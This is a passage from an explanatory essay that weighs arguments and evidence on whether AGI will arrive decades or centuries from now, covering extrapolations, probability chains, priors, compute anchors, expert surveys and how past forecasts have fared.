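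Specialised systems provide better support for the sceptics. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a team called Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that can run offline, in a competition whose results came out on December 4. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard set-up, though the competition used different hidden games. An entry built for one competition doesn't have to do office work or prove theorems, so a high score on these games doesn't require general intelligence.

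If failing a test is evidence that a system lacks an ability, passing it must be at least some evidence that the system has it, though the two may not be equally strong. Suppose a system with the ability passes 95% of the time, and one without it passes 50% of the time because of special preparation. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the system has the ability should lower that to 9% if the system fails, but raise it only to 66% if it passes. Sceptics can therefore consistently treat the March failures as stronger evidence than the November successes. But they can't dismiss the successes entirely, and success on several unrelated tests would be much harder to explain by special preparation.

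Marcus expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and its weak score on office-like work supports that prediction. The prediction is more useful than a general distrust of tests because later models could prove it wrong.

### From a missing ability to a long wait

None of these gaps shows by itself that AGI is far off. An argument for that conclusion needs four premises.

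1. AGI requires a certain ability.
2. Existing systems lack it.
3. Scaling up current methods won't supply it.
4. Finding a method that does will take decades.

Most of the evidence sceptics offer concerns the second premise, and some concerns the third. Supporting the fourth requires an estimate of how long such gaps usually take to close, which sceptics rarely provide.

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to arguing from ignorance. The group, which includes the AI researcher Julian Togelius, suggests that progress may run into "conceptual bottlenecks" and that AGI may need breakthroughs in cognitive science that nobody has made. They say nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI, because anyone who knew how to build it would have done so already. They are responding to a prediction that AI will fully automate AI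 research by 2028, and they are right that the prediction's supporters can't rule out such bottlenecks.

But Hattiangadi and colleagues also call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI baseless, and the chance of the catastrophe that might follow minuscule. The lack of a roadmap is a reason to be uncertain about the date, which could be early as well as late. It is also weaker evidence that AGI is far off than it would be for a bridge or a rocket, because developers of neural networks often get abilities that they didn't know how to design. In March, for example, there was no roadmap for ARC-AGI-3 that people outside the laboratories could check.

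In a 2018 passage quoted by AI Impacts, Brooks predicted that human-level AI would take "hundreds of years". He compared it to gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists detected in 2015, and to controlled nuclear fusion, which forecasts had put forty years away for over sixty years. These examples show that some problems take a very long time, but others are solved much faster. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the first reactor was running nine years later. Brooks gives no good reason to think AI will be one of the slow cases.

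Past gaps in AI's abilities are a closer comparison, and the time they took to close varies widely. AI systems took about five years to do well on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. The winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Open-ended question answering was on AI Impacts' list of problems that had gone unsolved for decades, and chatbots could do it well within about five years. These cases probably make progress look faster than it is, because researchers work hardest on things they can measure. An ability without a clear test, such as inventing a fruitful concept, could take much longer.

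Catastrophic forgetting is the strongest argument for a long wait, since it has been a known problem for 37 years. Judging by its age alone, a reasonable guess might be that it will last about another 37. But it could be solved sooner, because far more people are working on it than in 1989, with vastly more computing power. A system that kept good enough records might not need to solve it at all. Patel, who considers this kind of learning the main obstacle, gave even odds in 2025 that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032.

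## Can rates of progress or chains of conditions put AGI decades or centuries away?

A few sceptics estimate how long AGI will take. Some extrapolate from past progress, some multiply the probabilities of each condition that must be met, and some start from how long other inventions took. Their estimates range from about twenty years to several centuries.

### Hanson's extrapolation

In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that AI research on probability, his field until 1993, had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years. He had noticed no acceleration, and a few colleagues who had been in the field as long roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he asked other experts he met the same question.

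If a field covers 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/0.05 = 400 years at that rate, of which 380 remain. At 10%, it takes 200 years, of which 180 remain. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson concluded that half of AI's subfields would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and that a broadly capable AI would take longer because it needs most of those subfields to get there.

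The answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie 20% for language, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robots that grasp things. In constraint solving, which includes problems like timetabling, Boi Faltings said computers had passed people more than twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts about 15 respondents, of whom four thought progress was speeding up, three steady and two slowing down. Extrapolating their answers gives a typical wait of 372 years. AI Impacts got 36 years when it applied the same calculation to a larger survey.

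The centuries come from assuming a constant speed. Suppose instead that a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years, and that its speed then doubles every D years. The remaining time T satisfies

(f/20) × (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1) = 1 − f.

| Covered in the first 20 years | Years left at constant speed | Speed doubles every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
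| 1% | 1,980 | 122 | 71 | 41 |
| 5% | 380 | 76 | 48 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 57 | 38 | 23 |

Even slow acceleration removes most of the projected wait for AGI, and it affects the estimate more than whether the experts said 5% or 10%. It would also have been hard to notice in 2012, since a rate of progress that doubles every 20 years rises by only 3.5% a year.

Some of the answers can now be checked. Cardie's 20% in 2013 implied human-level language in about 2093, and Henry Kautz's 10% in 2016 implied 2196, although Kautz had noticed faster progress in the previous five years. Given the chatbots of 2026, it is hard to believe that human-level language is still 67 years away, let alone 170. Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping has held up better. The extrapolation probably failed for language partly because it treats subfields as advancing separately, whereas training large networks on text improved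 translation, question answering and programming all at once.

Hanson also argues more broadly that people are bad at judging how far AI has to go. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls reading about dramatic AI demonstrations in 1983, when he was a graduate student, and leaving for Silicon Valley because human-level AI seemed close. He says such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He puts AGI at about 2150, decades earlier than his original extrapolation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that progress is unlikely to come in jumps big enough for AGI to arrive without much warning.

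Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust a single impressive demonstration. But if people are bad at judging these distances, the estimates from experts who said "5%" are unreliable too.

### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer forecast only the probability by 2043 and say that the chances are substantially higher later. Sanders worked at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK, and they wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than the cost of human labor, which they put at $25 an hour. They list ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

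| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
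| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and say it is difficult to get a result above 10%. The calculation below raises four of the inputs one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Result |
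|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Running cost from 16% to 80% | 2.0% |
| Learning speed from 40% to 90% | 4.5% |
| Algorithms from 60% to 95% | 7.1% |
| Robots from 60% to 90% | 10.7% |

So they are right about the arithmetic. They also admit that any product of ten probabilities is almost certain to be small. Even if each of ten conditions has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is only 11%.

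Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as every condition is necessary and each probability fully accounts for the earlier conditions having been met. Critics doubted that either was true here.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that many of the conditions are sources of delay, so a forecaster should add up the delays. A war over Taiwan, for example, would make AGI harder to build by 2043 but not impossible. Progress on one condition can also make up for a shortfall in another. Suppose AGI has to become 10,000 times cheaper, and that chips and software will each independently improve by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, with equal chances. If both must improve at least 100-fold, the probability is ⅔ × ⅔ = 44%. But a 1,000-fold gain in one can make up for only a 10-fold gain in the other, so the real probability is 67%. With ten conditions, the error can be much larger.

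Sanders replied that the cost estimate already averages over a wide range of computing needs, and that the war figure is the chance of avoiding a war bad enough to push AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace. Christiano conceded that part of the criticism of the cost step had been unfair. But making the probabilities conditional doesn't answer the point about trade-offs, because a huge expansion of chip production isn't a condition for AGI if very good software would make it unnecessary.

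Another objection, which Kaufman quotes from Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is that people rarely raise their estimates for later stages far enough to reflect success at earlier ones. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 counted six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and so put his overall chance at roughly 2%. But clearing four hurdles would show that a candidate was stronger than he had looked at the start, so the last two should have had much better odds.

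In the same way, cheap AI that can learn any job would help a great deal with designing robots and building power stations. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer say they allowed for this, and that their 46% figure for chips and power would otherwise have been much lower. They also rightly point out that an AGI can't help build the chips needed to train it, though they accept that weaker AI systems could.

The list also leaves out events that would speed up progress toward AGI. One commenter noted that a war over Taiwan appears only as a threat, although governments at war might spend heavily on AI. The commenter gave perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion would make AGI by 2043 more likely. Sanders agreed that the odds of derailment by war might be too pessimistic, because they assumed that chip production would stay as concentrated in Taiwan as it is now. Sanders also told a critic that the paper had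 given no explicit probability to some scenarios, and that including them would produce "much higher numbers".

Christiano and Sanders disagreed most about AI that does AI research. Christiano expected it to radically shorten the time to AGI. Sanders reasoned that if AI did half the work at a laboratory of 400 people, the laboratory would have the output of 800 people, which would be useful but not transformative. Sanders also thought researchers would soon be waiting for chips instead.

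### What has happened to the conditions since 2023

The running-cost figure looks the worst. It depends heavily on an estimate that matching a brain takes 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. Christiano suggested testing the estimate against self-driving cars. Driving uses perception, prediction, planning and control, so it might take roughly a tenth of the computation a brain does. On the paper's estimate, that would be at least 10¹⁹ operations a second, but self-driving cars had computers that did about 10¹⁴. If the estimate were right, such cars should hardly work, yet Waymo's driverless taxis do, within limits.

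Sanders said that lowering the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%, which alone would raise the final answer to between 0.65% and 0.9%. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The most capable agents can still be expensive because they do far more computation on each task.

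The 60% for algorithms also looks low after a year in which AI systems proved major theorems, though one could still argue that learning on the job needs a further idea. Evidence on the learning-speed condition is mixed. GPT-6 Astra quickly mastered unfamiliar games, but a game responds instantly and a failed attempt does no harm, whereas Sanders and Allyn-Feuer were worried about skills that need slow feedback from the real world, such as teaching children to swim. Robots have improved but are nowhere near cheap and good enough to do most physical jobs.

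By December 2026 no war, pandemic, depression or law had derailed AI development. This is weak evidence, because only about a sixth of the period had passed. If the risks are spread evenly over the years, getting this far without one raises the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment from 38% to about 45%.

A defensible revision could therefore put the probability at several per cent or well above 10%. Most of the remaining doubt would be about robots and factories, which many definitions of AGI don't require.

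### Priors and reference classes

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should expect if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and hadn't succeeded. The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. If the chance in the first year was p, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is

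1/(1/p + n).

To choose p, Davidson looked at four reference classes: ambitious technologies that a scientific field was openly trying to develop, very high-impact technologies, developments that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He chose 1/300 as his central value. After 64 years of failure, from 1957 to 2020, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364, and the chance of success by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. With p = 1/100, the chance by 2036 is 9%, and with p = 1/1,000 it is 1.5%.

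It may be better to count trials by researchers' work or computation than by calendar year, since AI research uses far more people and computing power now than in 1960. Counting this way puts more trials into each future year. Davidson weighed these versions together and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

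A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the report, called the approach useless because there was no clear "first trial" and no sensible way to give it a probability. The complaint has some force, since the answer depends mostly on the probability chosen for the first trial. Sixty-four years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364.

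Base rates from these reference classes are also reliable only while the processes behind them stay the same. Mathematical conjectures, for example, seemed to be resolved at a slow, steady rate until the wave of AI results in 2026.

Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be revised after looking at what AI can do. Suppose the systems of 2026 are ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Then the odds of 8 to 92 become 80 to 92, and the probability rises from 8% to 47%. The factor of ten is debatable, but anyone who quotes 8% today is in effect assuming a factor of one.

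### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation training a transformative AI would take by comparing that training with several biological processes. The most demanding comparison is with evolution, and it quantifies the worry that evolution had resources no human project could match.

1. Animals with nerve cells have existed for about a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds.
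2. At any time there were perhaps 10²¹ of them, mostly tiny creatures such as worms, whose nervous systems did about 10⁴ operations a second on average.
3. Together they performed about 10²⁵ operations a second, and so roughly 10⁴¹ over the whole period.

Suppose the largest training runs now use about 10²⁷ operations. To reach the evolution anchor, they would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴, or about 46.5 doublings. If the computation in a training run quadruples every year, that takes 23 years. If spending stops growing and the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it takes 116 years. Better algorithms that halve the requirement every 2.5 years would reduce this to 58 years. The long tail therefore depends on both the evolution anchor and a slowdown in spending.

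Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10%, and her median date was about 2050. Evolution's computation is usually an overestimate of what is needed, since evolution had no written record to learn from and wasn't directed at intelligence. The requirement could still be higher, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck and because the sum leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. But systems trained with about a hundred-trillionth of those 10⁴¹ operations now do research mathematics, which makes it hard to believe that general intelligence needs all of them.

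### Arrival and adoption

More recent arguments for a long wait accept that AI is improving quickly. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until AI can fully automate remote work, meaning jobs done entirely through a computer. Erdil thought most people would find this estimate aggressive, though it is late by the standards of AI companies.

Erdil saw no trend that would require AI to automate everything within two or three years. He expected agents to struggle with things that people find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. He also doubted that AI could set off an explosion of progress by improving its own software without a matching increase in chips. For example, if a research project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half running experiments on a fixed number of chips, infinitely fast thinking and coding would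 only double its speed. AI could do better by choosing experiments more wisely, but how much better is an empirical question.

AI may be able to automate remote work before it has a large effect on the economy. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil's median date for US economic growth to exceed 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060, ten to fifteen years after his date for the automation of remote work.

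Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this delay central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and firms as separate stages, and expect the whole process to take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories took about forty years to gain much from it because owners had to rebuild them around many small motors and change how people worked. Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor achieved little.

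Hospitals, courts and power companies may well be slow to hand decisions to AI, for good reasons, but slow adoption is compatible with AGI arriving next year. A system that could do every job would still be an AGI if the law let it do only half of them. Slow adoption would affect the arrival date only indirectly, by reducing the revenue AI companies can spend on research. The slow electrification of factories may also become a less reliable precedent as AI improves, because AI, unlike an electric motor, could help redesign the workplaces that use it.

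### Acceleration in 2026

Arguments that assume a constant rate of progress are weaker if progress is speeding up, and several measures suggest that it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the old estimate was that this length doubled every 7 months, but for models released since 2024 it has doubled about every 3.5 months. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working year, about 250 times as long, takes eight doublings, or 56 months at the old rate and 28 at the new one. However, an employer would want more than a 50% success rate, and jobs include much that no software test covers.

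Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, rose in a straight line throughout. On that benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on training for. So part of the acceleration may reflect what companies chose to train for.

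METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) is harder to explain that way. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any training on particular tasks. METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures for its own models that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computation removes a similar fraction of the remaining avoidable error, and so a smaller amount each time. A faster fall therefore suggests better methods, a much larger increase in computation, or both. The figures cover only one company and one kind of text, OpenAI's own code, and nobody can convert a given drop in loss into a date for AGI, but they are strong evidence against the idea that the basic method had stopped producing improvements.

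### Power, chips and money

Acceleration can't continue forever on physical inputs alone. If the largest AI computing cluster costs $50 billion in 2026 and that cost grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $4.9 trillion by 2031, or roughly 4% of what the world economy now produces in a year. By 2034 it would be about $76 trillion, which nobody could pay unless AI had already made the world much richer.

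Power and chip supplies could become limits sooner. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. As Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the agency expects late grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. More efficient chips will do more computation per unit of electricity, but hardly enough to sustain a fourfold increase every year, which would multiply computation by about 1,000 in five years.

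Investors may also lose patience. In 2023 Sanders argued that if investors believed in transformative AGI, they would be spending far more on it. A 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion. That argument is weaker now, because the data-centre boom is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in US history, according to the economist Jason Furman in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). But AI shares fell sharply the same month. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters attributed the fall partly to worries about financing and returns.

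These limits give the best surviving argument for a long wait. Much of AI's progress has come from rapidly growing spending, and if that growth ends before AGI arrives, later progress will depend more on slower gains in chips and ideas. If the chance of AGI were 10% a year through 2032 and 2% a year after that, the median date would be about the end of 2035, but there would still be a 13% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive until after 2100. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a forecast with an early median can still allow for a wait of many decades.

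## What do expert surveys and past predictions say about late arrival?

The best-known expert forecasts come from three surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran with colleagues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Newer panels have answered more direct questions about whether AGI will arrive this century, and several well-known forecasters regularly update their published predictions.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

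The respondents had all recently published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, because it includes physical work. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of all tasks by | Even chance of all occupations by |
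|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, to 2060, and then by thirteen years in the 2023 survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey invited authors from six publications and conferences, up from two. But authors from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest, so the shift seems to reflect changed opinions.

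These dates come from averaging curves that the researchers fitted to each person's three pairs of year and probability, so they don't represent a typical respondent's answer. The researchers entered "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents said never and everyone else was certain of success by 2050, the average probability would therefore stay at 80% after 2050 over any period of practical interest.

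### All tasks and all occupations

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the 2023 respondents predicted that machines would reach this level 69 years later for all occupations than for all tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. The people who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. These respondents also were not told to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

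A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI being able to do all tasks, and their combined answer put the 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years, and their combined answer put it 34 years away.

The same survey gives 2116 on one question and 2047 on another, so people can quote it for or against late arrival. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines answers to the two questions with equal weight, and finds that the median expert gave a 20% chance of arrival by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%, a range so wide that the disagreement is more informative than the average.

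The results also depend on who replies. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three conferences and found that those at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner.

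Grace's 2023 survey had a broader sample, and its invitations described the subject only vaguely so that people with strong views would not be more likely to take part. Only 15% of recipients replied. The researchers checked whether the low response rate had distorted the results and found no evidence of a large distortion. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field.

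### The chance that AGI will not arrive this century

Few surveys report how many people think AGI will never come. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose "never", and 28 of the 170 did so when asked for the year by which they would be 90% confident that it would exist. Seven did so when asked about 50% confidence. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said never, and about two thirds said more than 25 years away. Some of those who said never may still have thought AGI possible, since superintelligence is a much higher standard.

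The best current figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, which leaves about a 20% chance that it arrives later or never. The median was the same among superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The 20% is a typical panelist's probability, not the share of panelists who think AGI will never arrive.

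The 20% also covers outcomes other than impossibility. AGI might arrive in 2130, or a war or a ban might prevent it. The question was whether most panelists would agree that AGI exists, so a system might also qualify without most of them agreeing that it does, which is easy to imagine after the arguments over GPT-6 Astra. The typical panelist's probability that AGI is impossible must therefore be well below 20%.

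The median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters apply only if AGI arrives this century. On that condition, experts put the chance of its arrival at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the experts' median date.

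Readers can confuse forecasts of a panel's opinions with forecasts about AI. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* objected that the institute had presented predictions of panelists' future opinions as predictions about AI itself, and the institute corrected its report.

Other groups have left similar amounts of probability for the next century or never. The 2022 figures for superforecasters and experts below come from a forecasting tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

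| Group | Year | Milestone | Chance it won't happen by about 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 25% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | The same | 15% |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2022 | Transformative AI, if no catastrophe comes first | 19% |
| AI researchers, both questions combined | 2023 | Machines can do all tasks or occupations | 20% |
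| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 20% |

The agreement is striking given how much the milestones differ, though it may partly reflect people choosing 20% for anything they consider unlikely but not very unlikely. The tournament's superforecasters had a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, so median dates have moved much more since 2022 than the estimated chance of no AGI this century. That makes some sense, because better AI systems are evidence about the date but provide little evidence about wars, bans or unforeseen obstacles.

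*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 43 superforecasters gave AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament lacked expertise in AI and made predictions about the growth of computing power that soon proved wrong.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

People on the forecasting platform Metaculus expected AGI much sooner than these panels did. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that in February 2026 their combined forecast was 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for a more demanding version. Users choose which questions to answer, so people who expect rapid progress may be over-represented.

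The most closely watched revisions come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Two of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

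| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | The group's forecasts become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains the April revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the November revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In November, they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They made the revision mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much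 by November had been less than 4%. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, so a large revision rested on an uncertain estimate.

Articles can cite a forecast after the forecaster has revised it. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, used a January estimate by Kokotajlo as evidence of growing doubt about AGI. By the time the article came out in October, Kokotajlo had shortened his timeline.

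These two were not unusual. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks individual forecasters, only one of whom, Benjamin Todd, moved their forecast earlier during 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their forecast earlier. Perfectly rational forecasters couldn't predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. The post still takes the pattern as a hint about where opinion is heading, which is reasonable if forecasters tend to react too slowly.

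### How recent forecasts have done

Mathematics gives the clearest test of these predictions. In 2023, the AI researchers thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems worth publishing in top journals, and 27 years for a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI appears to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, about three years after the survey. Formally validating the solution could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. The respondents also named computing and mathematics more often than any other field when asked which jobs would be among the last to be automated.

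Todd also cites a later survey, from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving such a problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more accurate. Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that they gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. That forecast wasn't absurd, since events with a 20% chance do happen, but this one came at the early end of what they expected.

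Todd found that forecasters also underestimated progress on most other questions he checked, and that he had done the same. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that whatever they expected in six months was likely to take six to eighteen months.

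Todd's questions mostly concern benchmarks and company revenue over about 18 months of unusually fast progress. The misses are related, since one wave of better models can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. He also notes that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. The results are a good reason to suspect that a median of 2050 is too late, particularly since the panel gave that estimate before GPT-6 Astra and the year's major proofs. They are weaker evidence about whether AGI will arrive this century at all.

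### Older predictions in both directions

In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians fall in the same range, at 21 and 24 years from 2026. Forecasts at this distance have a poor record, though that doesn't show that these are wrong.

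Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions more closely in 2014. They thought Dreyfus had been largely right about the weaknesses of the AI programs of 1965. Searle's Chinese room argument is harder to grade, because it accepts that the program could behave perfectly. The three researchers concluded that experts were generally overconfident, and that forecasts based on an explicit model did better than those based on judgement alone.

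Confident predictions have failed on both sides.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | They could not in 1985 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still employ and train them |
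| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers cannot translate natural language | They now do so routinely |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979: any program that can beat everyone at chess will have general intelligence | Deep Blue could only play chess |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019: no computer will converse on an open-ended range of topics | People discuss almost anything with chatbots |

The optimists in this table mostly underestimated how long something would take, while the sceptics mostly doubted, wrongly, that a machine could do it at all or could do it without many other abilities. That pattern is consistent with AGI being possible but taking longer than enthusiasts expect.

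Some sceptics have changed their minds. In 2008 Hofstadter doubted that machines would match human intelligence in the next couple of centuries. In 2023 he told an interviewer that his core beliefs about AI were collapsing.

Lists like this one are a poor guide to how often each side is right. A claim that AI will do something by 2025 can be checked at the end of 2025, but a claim that no machine will ever do it can be proven false and never confirmed. If sceptics named 100 things that machines will never do, and machines later did 40 of them, a list of the settled cases would contain 40 failures and no successes, even if the other 60 claims were correct.

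The results also depend on which predictions are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) finds that only one of five settled predictions came true. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked at much of the same period and found that nearly everyone had been too pessimistic. The two findings are compatible because the ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, while Todd mainly used answers to questions that forecasting panels had set in advance.

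### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

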